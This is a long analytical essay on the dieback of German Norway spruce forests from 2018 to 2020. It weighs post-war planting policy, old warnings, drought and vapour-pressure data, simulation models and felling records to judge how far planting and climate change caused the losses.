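Foresters also influenced the species mix after planting, because a stand needs tending for decades and each thinning is a chance to favour one species over another. In South Baden, they went on removing beech. By 1952 forestry had returned to normal, and that year the German Forestry Council called for higher yields to be the central goal, with legislation and organization subordinate to it. Stengele attributes nearly thirty more years of systematic cuts in the share of broadleaved trees to the soil-rent doctrine. One head of the regional forest directorate,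 however, set aside large parts of the public forest in the Markgräflerland for oak, which shows that other choices were possible. Elsewhere the directorate preferred conifers because they grew faster and paid better.

A stand planted in 1947 was therefore only weakly optimized, for rapid cover under severe constraints. If foresters spent the next thirty years cutting out its beech to raise income, they made it an optimized stand in the ordinary sense. Premise 1 holds for most public forest and for large estates run on similar lines. It is doubtful for small private woods, where the evidence suggests that owners acted at least as much from imitation and habit as from deliberate optimization.

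### Four meanings of "hidden"

Premise 5 is harder to judge because people can mean at least four things when they call the weakness of the spruce forests hidden:

- Nobody knew about it.
- Specialists knew, but the people who owned and managed the forests did not.
- Foresters knew, but the yield tables and prices they worked with left it out.
- People knew and failed to act, or acted too slowly.

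The danger was known. The Harz had lost its spruce to wind and beetles around 1800, and between 1890 and 1894 nun moth caterpillars stripped the spruce forests around Munich bare. Karl Gayer, a forestry professor in Munich, warned in the nineteenth century against giving up mixed forests. Brosinger and Östreicher name Karl Rebel, Konrad Rubner and Josef Köstler among those who later made similar arguments.

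A beetle outbreak in the 1940s somewhat resembled the one that began in 2018. In 1944 the national forest office, short of workers, stopped requiring crews to strip the bark from felled timber, which gave beetles plenty of places to breed. The forced fellings and the hot, dry summer of 1947 followed. In 1948 South Baden had 677,000 cubic metres of beetle-killed wood. After a second drought in 1949, foresters needed until the end of 1952 and large amounts of the insecticide DDT to control the outbreak. They were already planting spruce in the clearings while it continued.

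The storms of recent decades made the risks of pure spruce stands even clearer. Vivian and Wiebke in 1990, Lothar in 1999 and Kyrill in 2007 flattened such stands over large areas. Beetle damage in Bavaria subsided again after the 1990 storms but barely declined after 2003.

### The warnings of 2007 to 2009

Foresters also had warnings about the climate. Kölling (2007), in *Klimahüllen für 27 Waldbaumarten*, compared the climates in which 27 tree species grow naturally with the present and future climate of Germany's forests. For each species, he plotted the combinations of average temperature and yearly rainfall at every point in its natural range. The most common 95 percent form the species' "climate envelope". He did the same for Germany's forest area for 1950 to 2000 and for 2071 to 2100, assuming a fairly modest warming of 1.8 °C.

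A species becomes more vulnerable as the overlap between the two envelopes shrinks. Kölling identified spruce as one of the especially vulnerable species and beech as well suited to both climates. Applied to Bavaria, his approach implied that warm areas would grow from 14 percent of the state to 84 percent even under a moderate scenario.

The method is crude, and Kölling himself pointed out that it leaves out soils and the seasonal timing of rain. It may also exaggerate the danger to spruce, because a tree's natural range depends on its competitors as well as on the climate. Beech crowds spruce out of many places where spruce grows well if foresters remove the beech. The envelope shows where spruce can compete without foresters' help, which it had been receiving in Germany for two centuries.

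Other warnings described how the trees would die. Kölling and Zimmermann's *Die Anfälligkeit der Wälder* (2007) explains that more frequent droughts could both weaken trees and strengthen their pests, and calls the recent beetle outbreaks in spruce the first signs of this. In 2009, nine years before the dieback began, Günter Biermayer wrote in the opening chapter of the Bavarian volume that recent experience suggested beetles would limit spruce more than drought itself would.

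These warnings reached well beyond specialists. Kölling's envelopes appeared in a trade journal for working foresters, where Bolte and Ibisch (2007) also wrote that heatwaves could become much longer by the end of the century. Kölling (2008) made the case to readers outside forestry in *Neue Bäume braucht das Land*. Mixed forest had been a public cause since at least 1951, when the president of West Germany published a poem about it.

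The advice against planting pure spruce in warm lowlands was old and simple. The Bavarian officials who gave it complained that owners didn't believe them, which implies that the owners had heard it. Hlásny and colleagues observe that scientific knowledge about bark beetles takes a long time to reach forest managers and policy makers, but this delay mostly affects knowledge about how to handle an outbreak.

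### What the yield tables left out

The idea that the danger was missing from the calculations has more to it. A yield table gives the volume of timber in a stand of a given species at each age, provided that the stand survives and gets regular thinning. If storms or beetles destroy a share h of stands every year, the share still standing at age T is

S = (1 − h)^T

If 1 percent of the surviving stands are lost each year, 45 percent reach age 80. The harvest in the yield table is correct for those stands but far too high as an average for all the stands planted. A forester who uses the table's figure in the soil-rent formula will overestimate the value of spruce, and the error grows with the length of the rotation. Timber prices don't correct it, because a sawmill pays the same for a log however many neighbouring stands failed.

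By 2009, though, economists had begun to include the risk of losing spruce in their calculations. In the Bavarian volume, Thomas Knoke of the Technical University of Munich describes a calculation of which mix of five species would return 145 euros per hectare per year with the least financial risk. With a moderate risk of losing the spruce, the best mix was about 45 percent spruce. When the researchers lowered its chances of survival, the share fell by only about ten percentage points. Spruce could seed itself, whereas an owner would have to buy seedlings of a replacement such as Douglas fir.

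Knoke's result makes it hard to argue that foresters kept so much spruce only because they overlooked the risk. Someone who accounted for the risk in 2009 might still have wanted a third of the forest to be spruce. But the calculation supported spreading investment over several species, so it does not justify the hundreds of thousands of hectares in Bavaria that were almost entirely spruce.

### Conversion before 2018

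State governments did act on what they knew. In August 1991 Lower Saxony's cabinet adopted a plan for the state-owned forests, *Langfristige ökologische Wald-Entwicklung in Niedersachsen* (Landesregierung Niedersachsen, 1991). Spruce then covered 28 percent of this forest, and many stands were single-aged, unmixed and known from experience to be prone to damage, according to *25 Jahre ökologische Waldentwicklung in den Niedersächsischen Landesforsten* (Aßmann, Böckmann et al., 2016). The plan allowed pure stands only on the poorest or most extreme tenth of the land.

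The planners of 1991 were concerned mainly with air pollution, which many Germans then feared would kill the forests, and with nature conservation. They also pointed out that nobody could foresee the timber market and that it was unwise to depend on a few species. Drought was not their main worry, but preparing for it would have required much the same plan, which was to replace single-species spruce stands with mixtures suited to the site.

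Bavaria made a similar change with its 1975 forest law, after which foresters there began to bring back broadleaved trees. The table compares targets with outcomes. *Wald in Niedersachsen* (2016) is the source for changes across all of Lower Saxony's forests, including private ones.

| Forest | Period | Target or change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower Saxony, state-owned | From 1991, over about one stand lifetime | Conifers to fall from 63% to 35% of the area | Landesregierung Niedersachsen |
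| Lower Saxony, all owners | 1987–2012 | Spruce area down by more than 25,000 ha | *Wald in Niedersachsen* |
| Bavaria, all owners | 1987–2002 | Spruce area down by about 60,000 ha, to 1.06 million ha | LWF |
| Bavaria, private and municipal | 2008 | 7,000 ha of conversion with state subsidies | LWF |
| Bavaria, state-owned | 2008 | 6,600 ha of conversion | LWF |

The Bavarian decline was about 5 percent in 15 years. Most of it came from foresters replanting broadleaved trees where storms and beetles had cleared the ground, rather than from planned conversion. Young spruce, up to 20 years old or growing under older trees, still covered nearly 300,000 hectares in 2002. Much of it dated from after the forest law and about a century after Gayer.

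### Why the forest changed so slowly

Most of the spruce was already growing, and unless a forester fells a stand early, its main species can be chosen only about once in 80 or 100 years. Lower Saxony aimed to reduce its conifer share by 28 percentage points over one stand lifetime. Assuming a lifetime of 100 years and an even pace, that is 0.28 points a year, so the share would have fallen by less than 8 points by 2018 even on schedule. Some conservationists and scientists wanted to clear unsuitable spruce at once, even if it was not ready to harvest. Brosinger and Östreicher rejected this as unworkable over a large area and economically indefensible.

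Owners could speed up the conversion to mixed forest by planting beech and fir under the old spruce decades before felling it. The Bavarian administration recommended this from a spruce age of 50 or even earlier on risky sites. But the owner had to pay for the seedlings, and the timber would go to their grandchildren.

Spruce was also a major source of income. It made up 54 percent of Bavaria's standing timber, and the timber group dominated by spruce supplied more than 70 percent of the harvest in the years before 2009. Aßmann and colleagues write that forestry and the timber industry still depended financially on softwood in 2016. Demand for softwood had risen for years, while the area under conifers had shrunk for more than two decades. An owner who converted spruce stands early would have given up the timber sawmills most wanted.

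Deer made the alternatives to spruce more expensive, because beech, oak and fir often need fencing. Knoke found that fencing and failed natural regeneration could cost a spruce-based forest business considerably more in the short run than climate change. Stengele found a 1950 forestry journal article that rejected any official role in controlling deer numbers. Nearly sixty years later, Brosinger and Östreicher still found too many deer in many parts of Bavaria.

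Laws that require owners to restock damaged land quickly are meant to protect the forest, but Hlásny and colleagues point out that they often lead to another uniform stand of a single age. Natural regrowth from widely different seed trees takes longer than the deadlines allow.

The remaining obstacle was the number of people who had to be persuaded. Bavaria alone has hundreds of thousands of forest owners, and Biermayer wrote that the state neither could nor wanted to force them. Some said the climate experts were exaggerating and that what had worked for their fathers and grandfathers would work for them. Biermayer also warned them not to be misled by the young spruce coming up by itself all over their woods, often most thickly where the site was worst for older trees.

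Knoke argued that when an owner can't estimate the risks, an even mixture of two or three species is a sensible choice, and a better one than waiting. Owners could reasonably object that nobody knew which species would suit the climate of 2080, but Knoke's approach didn't require them to know.

### What good growth concealed

Brosinger and Östreicher noticed that the owners who saw no need for change had mostly never lost a forest, while those who had lost stands to storms and beetles thought differently. Premise 5 would lead us to expect this, and the survival formula shows how it can happen. If 1 percent of stands fail every year, 45 percent of people who own a single stand will see it grow for 80 years without a disaster, and their experience will give them honest reasons to think spruce is safe.

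A state forest administration with thousands of stands was less likely to overlook the weakness of spruce than a single owner who saw only his own wood, because its harvest statistics showed the damage on a much larger scale. In the ten years before 2009, about half of the spruce harvest in Bavaria's state forests was unplanned, largely because of storms and beetles.

The forestry profession therefore knew of the danger but acted on it too slowly, and the record best supports reading "hidden" in this sense. Premise 5, as written, is true mainly of owners who judged spruce by their own trees.

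Almost nobody knew how soon the losses would come or how large they would be, and simulation models did not predict this either. Kölling's projections were for 2071 to 2100. In 2009, about 260,000 hectares of pure spruce in Bavaria's private and municipal forests stood in warm, dry areas and needed urgent conversion. At the subsidized pace of 7,000 hectares a year, converting them would have taken 37 years, until about 2045, even if all of that work had gone into these stands. That was early enough according to the projected dates, but foresters in the dry west of Middle Franconia, where beetles had already killed spruce over wide areas, had reason to think it was too late.

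## Whether 2018–2020 was a distribution shift

The spruces began to die in large numbers in 2018, half a century before the period Kölling's projections cover. Either the climate had already changed enough to matter, or Germany had a run of bad years that its old climate could also have produced. Only a changed climate would be the distribution shift that premise 3 requires. Premise 2, that spruce suited past conditions, is open to doubt too, because most of the trees stood outside the species' natural range.

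### What counts as a shift

Let x be the weather a stand meets in a given year and y the share of its trees that die. The average yearly loss depends on how often each kind of year comes, P(x), and on the loss such a year causes, E(y | x):

E(y) = Σ P(x) · E(y | x)

where the sum runs over all kinds of year. A shift can change either part. Hot, dry summers may become more common while each one kills as many trees as it would have before, which machine-learning researchers call covariate shift. Or the weather may stay the same while a given summer kills more trees than it used to, which they call concept shift. Heavy losses can also come without any shift, when a kind of year that was always possible but rare finally happens.

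As an invented example, suppose ordinary years kill 0.5 percent of a stand and severe droughts kill 10 percent. With one severe drought per century, the average loss is 0.6 percent a year. If severe droughts come every fifth year, the average loss rises to 2.4 percent. If they still come once a century but kill 40 percent, it is 0.9 percent. An owner who has just lost 10 percent of his trees can't tell from that loss whether severe droughts now come once a century or every five years.

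Whether a change counts as concept shift or covariate shift depends on what x includes. By 2018 many German spruces had reached the age that beetles prefer, so the same weather would probably have killed fewer of them in 1975. That difference is a concept shift if x is only the weather, even though spruce biology has not changed, and a covariate shift if x also includes tree age and beetle numbers. The popular account of the dieback focuses on the weather, so the main question is whether P(x) changed for the weather alone.

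### Moving the trees, then the climate

Foresters had already caused one distribution shift by planting spruce in the lowlands, where P(x) differed from that of its native range. The climate then changed, shifting P(x) again.

*Climate-driven decline of Norway spruce in Central Europe* (Lisztes-Szabó, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a rough comparison of the shifts caused by planting and by warming. Norway spruce prefers an annual mean temperature of about 6 °C. In the Carpathian Basin, the lowland that includes Hungary, the mean has risen from around 10 °C to 11.5 °C. Planting spruce there put it in a climate about 4 °C warmer than it prefers, and warming added another 1.5 °C.

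In January 2024 the team asked Hungarian households about the spruces in their gardens and streets. Respondents counted 4,081 trees, of which 2,422 (59 percent) had died or shown signs of disease in 2023. Death rates were higher in counties with hotter summers. The 59 percent may be too high, since people with dying trees had more reason to respond. Street trees also grow in different conditions from forest trees. But many of these trees had survived the larger shift for years before they died. A limit at an annual mean temperature somewhere above 10 °C would explain that, although the annual mean is a crude measure of the conditions a tree faces in July.

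German and Czech lowland forests are cooler than the Hungarian plain. Das and colleagues studied a Czech landscape between 240 and 540 metres above sea level, where the annual mean temperature was 8.05 °C from 1961 to 1990, about 2 degrees above the value preferred by spruce. Spruce made up 57.7 percent of the trees, and most of it grew outside the conditions in which it can compete with other species. Even so, disturbance affected only about 0.5 percent of the growing timber a year between 1980 and 2010. If that rate had applied to whole stands, about two thirds of them would have survived 80 years.

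That is a decent record for a tree planted in unsuitable places, and it supports premise 2. The Bavarian state forests are evidence against the premise, because about half of their spruce harvest in the years before 2009 was unplanned. Spruce grew fast and made money for its owners in the old lowland climate, but it was always more vulnerable there than its growth suggested.

### How unusual the three years were

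In 2018 Central Europe, and Germany especially, had its warmest April to July since 1880. Rainfall from February to November averaged 58 percent of normal (Ionita, Dima and colleagues, 2021, *Past megadroughts in central Europe were longer, more severe and less warm*).

*Increased future occurrences of the exceptional 2018–2019 Central European drought* compares that drought with the equally notorious heat of 2003. The 2003 heat was concentrated in central and southern Europe, and ecosystems recovered soon after the summer. In 2018 the heat was concentrated in central and north-eastern Europe, and the drought continued after the summer ended.

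The SPEI is a drought index that combines rainfall and evaporation. Its values are scaled to roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and negative values mean dry conditions. *Functional traits explain growth response to successive hotter droughts* gives annual values of −2.06 for 2018, −1.76 for 2019 and −1.53 for 2020. On a bell curve, years at least that dry come about once in 50, 26 and 16 years, respectively. If years were independent and the climate stable, the chance of three such years in a row would be about 1 in 20,000.

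That last number overstates how unlikely the drought was, because people picked out these three years after seeing them, and a 40-year record contains 38 three-year runs that could have stood out in the same way. Even after allowing for this, the odds are roughly 1 in 500, so at least one of the assumptions is probably wrong. Dry years may tend to follow one another, the climate may have changed, or both.

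The drought also looks exceptional in longer records. *The 2018–2020 Multi‐Year Drought Sets a New Benchmark in Europe* (Rakovec, Samaniego and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs droughts back to 1766 and compares this one with them. According to innovations-report's *New drought benchmark in Europe*, the 2018–2020 drought affected about a third of Europe's land area, more than any other in those 250 years. It lasted 33 months, from April 2018 to December 2020. Only the drought of 1857 to 1860 was longer, at 35 months.

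Some of the same researchers had recently questioned whether the droughts of the early twenty-first century were as extreme as people thought (Hanel, Rakovec and colleagues, 2018, *Revisiting the recent European droughts from a long-term perspective*). Their paper came out on 22 June 2018, in the third month of the drought that would top their 250-year ranking.

Estimates of how rare the event was also depend on whether 2018–2020 counts as one drought or three. *An event-oriented database of meteorological droughts in Europe based on spatio-temporal clustering* uses an algorithm that groups dry weather by place and time, and finds three separate major droughts in that period. For a spruce, the distinction hardly matters if the soil never refills with water between droughts. *Cross-sectoral impacts of the 2018–2019 Central European drought and climate resilience*, which covers the German part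 of the Elbe basin, describes two years of exceptionally low rainfall whose effects lasted into 2020 because the soil was still depleted.

### The drying of the air

The case for a changed climate is stronger for the dryness of the air than for the lack of rain. Vapour pressure deficit is the difference between the moisture that air can hold and the moisture it does hold:

VPD = e_s(T) − e_a

The first term rises steeply with temperature. At 20 °C, air can hold about 23.4 hectopascals (hPa) of water vapour. At 65 percent relative humidity it holds 15.2 hPa, so the deficit is 8.2 hPa. At 21.5 °C, air can hold about 25.6 hPa. If the moisture stays at 15.2 hPa, the deficit is 10.4 hPa, or 27 percent more. Even if the moisture rises enough to keep the relative humidity at 65 percent, the deficit still grows by 9 percent. A warmer climate therefore tends to put more strain on trees even if rainfall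 stays the same.

*Recent human-induced atmospheric drying across Europe unprecedented in the last 400 years* (2023) reconstructs summer VPD from the oxygen in tree rings at 45 sites. Water with the lighter form of oxygen evaporates faster, so in dry air the water left in a leaf becomes richer in the heavier form. The tree then builds that oxygen into its wood. The researchers calibrated this signal against weather records and used measured values for the most recent decades.

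| Region | Mean summer VPD, 1600–2000 (hPa) | 1971–2000 | 1991–2020 | Rise from first column to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 7.39 | 7.74 | 8.48 | 15% |
| Eastern central Europe | 7.55 | 7.57 | 8.95 | 19% |
| Alps and Pyrenees | 12.03 | 12.05 | 13.44 | 12% |
| Southern Fennoscandia | 4.33 | 4.24 | 4.74 | 9% |

In eastern central Europe, summer air was on average almost exactly as dry from 1971 to 2000 as it had been over the previous four centuries. It became unusually dry only after 2000. A forester who planted spruce in 1955 and looked at the weather again in 1985 would have had no reason to think that summer air was drying out.

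To find the cause, the researchers compared 30-year averages of VPD from twelve climate models. Some runs included greenhouse gases and other human influences, while others included only natural ones such as the sun and volcanoes. In the natural runs, the average across models for 1991–2020 stayed within the pre-industrial range. The researchers put the probability that the recent level required human influence at more than 98 percent. Results varied considerably between models, and in a few, recent VPD was below the pre-industrial average. But the measured rise was larger than the average rise across the models, so the models do not seem to have overestimated it.

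This result, based on a 30-year average, shows that P(x) had shifted by 2018. That shift makes very dry summer air more likely in any given year, but the result does not establish that the lack of rain from 2018 to 2020 had the same cause.

### Whether earlier droughts were worse

Ionita and colleagues argue that the recent droughts were nothing new. They used a tree-ring reconstruction of summer drought from 1000 to 2012, covering an area from eastern France to Poland. It shows two long dry periods, roughly 1400–1480 and 1770–1840, which they call megadroughts. None of the years 2003, 2015 and 2018 is among the driest in the reconstruction or in the measurements since 1901. The Rhine and the Weser were at their driest in 1921.

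Both megadroughts occurred during cold periods, with harsh winters and springs. Ionita and colleagues link the droughts to low solar activity, volcanic eruptions, a cold North Atlantic, and persistent high pressure near the British Isles that kept rain away. They accept that the heat of the recent droughts was exceptional. Their measurements end in 2018, so they could not rank the 2018–2020 drought.

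The Elbe study reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the drought of 2018–2019 was probably the most severe in Central Europe for centuries, and perhaps for more than two thousand years. The two-thousand-year claim is based on carbon and oxygen isotopes in 147 living and ancient oaks from the Czech Republic and south-eastern Bavaria. In that record, the summers of 1508 and 1509 were slightly drier than 2018, but no four summers in a row were drier than 2015 to 2018.

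Part of the disagreement comes from method. Ionita's reconstruction uses traditional tree-ring data, in which growth stands in for moisture. Trees grow wider rings when they are young, so researchers have to remove the effect of age, which can also remove slow changes in the climate. *Removing the no-analogue bias in modern accelerated tree growth leads to stronger medieval drought* corrects for the fast growth of modern trees. The rings in the modern part of its dataset were 57 percent wider on average than the older ones. With the correction, medieval summers came out significantly drier than in earlier reconstructions, which makes modern droughts look less unusual.

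Isotopes largely avoid the problem of age, but they have not settled the dispute. In *Tree-ring stable isotopes from the European Alps reveal long-term summer drying*, Arosio, Leuenberger and colleagues (2025) used oxygen isotopes from 192 larches and pines near the treeline to build a record going back nearly 9,000 years. They found the driest summers in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which partly matches Ionita's second megadrought. The record has one value for every five years and ends in 2014, so it can't show how 2018 compares, and conditions in the high Alps are very different from those in a lowland spruce plantation.

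Spruce are affected by the heat of a drought as well as the lack of rain. If two summers both have rainfall within the historical range but one is 2 degrees warmer, the warmer one has drier air and may give the beetles time for another generation. Ionita's megadroughts therefore don't show that spruces had been through anything like 2018 before. The combination of drought and heat could be new even if there had been droughts as long and as deep.

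If Ionita and colleagues are right, though, lowland spruce was riskier than it looked even in the old climate. About 39 percent of the 100-year rotations that could have started between 1000 and 1900 would have overlapped with one of the two megadroughts. Two events in a thousand years are a weak basis for a forecast, and nobody knows how a modern plantation would have fared in a cool drought lasting decades. Beetles and a storm did destroy most of the Harz spruce around 1800, in the middle of the second megadrought, but that may be a coincidence.

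### A simulation in which only storms start outbreaks

Researchers had also built the experience of the past into their computer models of forests. The model that Das and colleagues used simulates individual trees, along with daily weather, storms, felling and beetles. In its original version, large beetle outbreaks start from windthrow, as they usually had in Europe. Without a storm, each hectare has an annual chance of infestation of

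1 / (365 × 4) = 0.000685

based on patches of 4 hectares and an average of 365 years between disturbances at any one place. Summer rainfall raises or lowers this chance, but never enough to start a large outbreak.

The Czech landscape was a hard test for the storm-only version because it had no major windthrow between 2000 and 2021. Beetles still attacked between 9 and 13 percent of the spruce every year from 2018 to 2021. Over the whole period from 2000, they affected 44 percent of the spruce timber according to felling records, and 46 percent of the spruce area according to satellite images. The storm-only version produced a figure of 6.6 percent. Its simulated losses rose slightly after 2017, peaked at 1.8 percent a year and subsided when the weather improved.

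The storm-only version missed about 85 percent of the damage, but its yearly losses correlated with the observed ones at an R² of 0.72, out of a maximum of 1. R² in this sense measures whether two series rise and fall together, whatever their size. A model that gave exactly one seventh of the true loss every year would score 1. Anyone who judged this version by its correlation would have trusted it.

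Das and colleagues then added drought as a second trigger. They multiplied the basic chance of infestation by

M = 438 / (1 + e^(−80(v − 0.84)))

where v is the average VPD of June and July in kilopascals (1 kPa is 10 hPa), with a weight of 70 percent on the current year and 30 percent on the year before. The curve is close to a switch. At a VPD of 0.80 a hectare has a 1.2 percent chance of infestation in a year, at 0.84 it has 15 percent, and at 0.90 almost 30 percent. The ceiling of 30 percent is the chance that the model gives to wind-felled trees.

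With the drought trigger, the simulation gave 47.5 percent of spruce timber affected between 2000 and 2021, and R² rose to 0.86. This close match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose the value of 0.84 to fit this same outbreak and had no independent data to test it on. Simulated losses also stayed high until 2021, although real losses peaked in 2019 and then collapsed.

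The failure of the storm-only version is more informative. Even with the real weather of those years, the old rule could not produce the outbreak, so something other than storms must have started it. Drought is the obvious candidate, though the exact threshold could easily differ elsewhere.

In the drought version, the outbreak is a covariate shift. The curve is the same in 1961 as in 2018, but from 1961 to 1990 the median VPD was only 0.62 and no year reached the steep part. Data from those decades alone would have suggested that drought could worsen an outbreak but never start one. Das and colleagues also counted future crossings of the threshold in 14 climate models, under moderate and high greenhouse gas scenarios.

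| Period | Years above 0.84 kPa, moderate path (range across models) | High path (range across models) |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–1990, measured | 0% | 0% |
| 2021–2050 | 24% (7–38%) | 18% (7–27%) |
| 2071–2100 | 19% (0–47%) | 46% (17–83%) |

The moderate path has more such years before 2050 than the high one, probably by chance, since the two paths have not yet diverged much and their ranges overlap. On either path, about one year in every four to six would cross a threshold that no year had crossed in three decades.

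Spruce losses depend heavily on the trigger. By 2100, the storm-only version loses an average of 43 percent of the original spruce timber, ranging from 10 to 72 percent across climate models. With the drought trigger, the loss is 92 percent and hardly differs between the two greenhouse-gas paths, because the beetles run out of mature spruce on both.

### What thirty quiet years can rule out

A record of 30 years without an event is easy to overrate. If the event has a chance p each year and the years are independent, the chance of seeing none in 30 years is (1 − p)^30. The highest p that would still leave a 5 percent chance of a clean record is

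p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The absence of such an event from 1961 to 1990 is compatible with an annual probability of up to about 9.5 percent. At that rate, a spruce stand would almost certainly experience one before harvest.

Much smaller risks also matter over the life of a forest. With an annual chance of 1 percent, the probability of at least one event in a rotation of 100 years is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

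A forester would need about 300 years without an event to show with the same confidence that the annual chance is below 1 percent. Neither large-scale spruce planting in Germany nor reliable weather records go back that far. Observing thousands of stands doesn't make up for the missing years, because they were all exposed to the same summers.

The record is even weaker evidence because real years are not independent. If dry years tended to come in pairs, 30 years would amount to only about 15 independent trials, and the upper bound for each two-year period would be 18 percent. Das's measure carries over part of the previous summer, so it links neighbouring years by design.

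The same arithmetic can also count against pure bad luck. If the climate of 1961–1990 had produced crossings in 18 percent of years, the rate projected for 2021–2050 on the high path, the chance of none in 30 years would have been about 0.3 percent. At 24 percent it would have been about 0.03 percent. The old record is compatible with a fairly high risk, but not with one as high as in these projections, so if they are roughly right, the climate has shifted.

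### Telling a rare draw from a changed climate

The outbreak itself is poor evidence for a shift. Suppose the threshold is crossed in 1 percent of years under the old climate and 20 percent under a new one. A single crossing then favours the new climate by 20 to 1. But the old record is also consistent with a rate of 9.5 percent, which would reduce the ratio to about 2 to 1. The result depends mostly on the old climate's crossing rate, which nobody measured well before 2018.

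Later years provide further evidence. Under the same assumptions, each year without a crossing reduces the 20-to-1 advantage by about a fifth, so ten such years would leave it at little more than 2 to 1. More crossings would quickly raise it. The Elbe study reports another exceptional drought across large parts of Europe in 2022, which would be unlikely if such droughts happened once a century, although a drought so soon after 2018–2020 could still be part of the same dry spell.

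The comparison of climate models with and without human influence is better evidence because it doesn't depend on waiting for rare events. Together with the measured rise in VPD, it makes a strong case that the climate German spruces faced in 2018 was different from the one most of them were planted in. Premise 3 is therefore true of heat and dry air. The lack of rain could still have been a rare event that would have happened even in the old climate, and the tree-ring records disagree too much to settle whether it was.

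Whether drought still affects spruce as it always has is a separate question. Researchers could test it by applying Das's threshold of 0.84, unchanged, to landscapes and decades that weren't used to choose it. South Baden in 1947 would be a weak test because the timber in its forests still had its bark and could have started an outbreak even in a cool, wet year.

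## How much was due to the planting and how much to the climate

Premise 4 is that the planting and the changed climate caused the losses together, so most of the trees would have lived if either had been different. Nobody can rerun the drought over a beech forest on the same slopes, so the evidence has to come from comparing stands, species and regions that differed in some respects but not others.

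### Three features of the planting

People who blame the planting may mean that spruce was the wrong species for the site, that a stand contained only one species, or that all its trees were the same age. Many German stands had all three features, so we can't tell from their losses alone which one mattered. A fair test has to compare stands that differ in only one of the three.

| Feature | Comparison that would isolate its effect |
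|---|---|
| Wrong species for the site | Pure, even-aged spruce on warm, dry sites and on cool, wet ones, under equally unusual weather; or spruce and beech of the same age on the same site |
| One species in the stand | Pure spruce and spruce mixed with other trees, on the same site and at the same age |
| Trees of one age | Even-aged spruce and spruce of many ages, on the same site and with the same share of other species |

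Pairs of forest stands that differ only in what was planted are rare, because foresters put spruce and beech on different soils and manage mixed stands differently from pure ones. Most of the research uses statistics or simulation to account for these differences.

### Twenty years of felling records

Ehrminger and colleagues compiled the largest German dataset on these questions. They matched 48,666 felling records from 1999 to 2019 to 27,154 even-aged stands in public forests in the uplands of Lower Saxony, Saxony-Anhalt and Hesse. Spruce grows naturally in this region only on the highest parts of the Harz, so almost all of it is secondary.

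Foresters there normally fell trees when they find beetle damage, so a list of fellings contains too many damaged stands. To correct for this, the researchers added the years in which a stand had no recorded felling and counted them as years without damage, which gave 369,559 stand-years. A stand counted as damaged in a given year if insects had damaged at least 1 percent of the wood felled there.

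They then modelled the probability of damage in a year, p, as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + f₉(x₉) + location

where each x is a property of the stand, the soil or the weather, and each f describes how the risk changes with it. The location term absorbs unexplained differences between places, such as the diligence of the local foresters. To compare the nine influences, the researchers moved one at a time across its range while they held the others at typical values, which included no damage in the previous year.

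| What the researchers varied | Change in yearly risk over the full range (percentage points) | Over the central 90% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Storm or beetle damage in the previous year | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Warmth of the previous year, relative to the stand's 30-year average | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Rainfall in the growing season | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Rainfall of the previous year, relative to the 30-year average | 3.1 | 0.2 |
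| Warmth of the growing season | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Average trunk diameter | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Share of spruce in the stand | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Water the soil can hold | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Share of spruce within 500 metres | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Ehrminger and colleagues conclude that climate matters much more than the make-up of the stand, but their ranking of factors depends on extreme values. When the highest and lowest 5 percent of values are excluded, the share of spruce ranks third, ahead of the current year's rainfall and warmth.

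### Why the share of spruce looks unimportant

Every stand in the data contained some spruce, so the model only compares stands with more spruce to stands with less. We can't use it to estimate what would have happened if foresters had planted beech instead, which would have left the spruce bark beetle almost nothing to breed in. The risk curve is steepest where spruce is scarce. Replacing a fifth of a pure spruce stand with other trees changes the risk very little, but this doesn't show that the choice of spruce mattered little.

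Part of the effect that the table lists under climate was also due to planting. The warmth of a growing season depends on the place as well as the year, and average temperatures in the study area range from about 4 °C to 11 °C. Planting spruce in the foothills exposed it to warmer summers every year, but the model attributes the extra risk to temperature. Only the two variables that compare the previous year with the stand's own average come close to measuring weather alone.

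Previous damage ranks first in the table, but it partly results from the other influences. If a high share of spruce makes an outbreak more likely this year, it also raises next year's risk through the beetles that remain. The researchers assumed no previous damage when they tested the share of spruce, so the 1.8 points leave out this indirect effect. The same is true of earlier storms and hot summers.

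The 1.8 points also describe a stand in average conditions, where the risk is low. In a model of this form, a change in one influence multiplies the odds of damage, so the number of points it adds depends on the starting risk. If a larger share of spruce doubled the odds, for example, it would add about 1 point to a risk of 1 percent but about 8 points to a risk of 10 percent. The share of spruce could therefore matter several times as much after a hot summer as the table suggests.

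A stand also keeps its share of spruce for decades, while an exceptionally warm year passes. An extra risk of 1.8 percentage points a year gives a 60 percent chance of at least one damaged year in 50, if the years are treated as independent. That damage might be minor, because the records count a stand that lost one group of trees the same as one that lost every tree. They also end in 2019, before the worst year of the dieback.

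The evidence on how surrounding spruce affects a stand's risk is weaker than the table implies. In the less restricted versions of the model, risk fell once spruce covered more than about 60 percent of the surrounding area. The researchers suggest that nearby spruce may draw beetles away from a stand when beetles are few. They considered a falling curve misleading for large outbreaks, so they forced it to level off. That is a reasonable judgment, but it means these records provide little independent support for the idea that a spruce-dominated neighbourhood endangers a stand.

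### What is known about age

In the same model, damage becomes more likely as the average trunk thickness increases, up to about 45 centimetres. This compares younger stands with older ones, but doesn't show whether a stand with trees of many ages is safer than one with trees of a single age, because Ehrminger and colleagues had too few mixed-age stands to include.

Uniform age might matter across a whole landscape because it makes stands susceptible at the same time. Suppose that foresters harvest spruce at 100 years and that beetles prefer trees over 60. If the stands are spread evenly across all ages, 40 percent of them are susceptible at any time. If foresters planted them all in the same decade, almost none are susceptible for about half a century, and then nearly all of them are. Mixing the ages would prevent a single drought from striking when nearly every stand is susceptible, but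 it would not protect the average tree over its lifetime, because each stand would still spend 40 years at risk.

Germany was between these two extremes in 2018. It had a lot of spruce from the post-war decades, but also much older and younger stands. It is still unknown how many trees a wider spread of ages would have saved.

### Differences between states and species

Losses varied greatly between the federal states. The table gives canopy cover loss between 2018 and 2024 as a share of each species' area in the state, using figures from Wegler and colleagues.

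| State | Spruce area lost (km²) | Spruce | Pine | Beech | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
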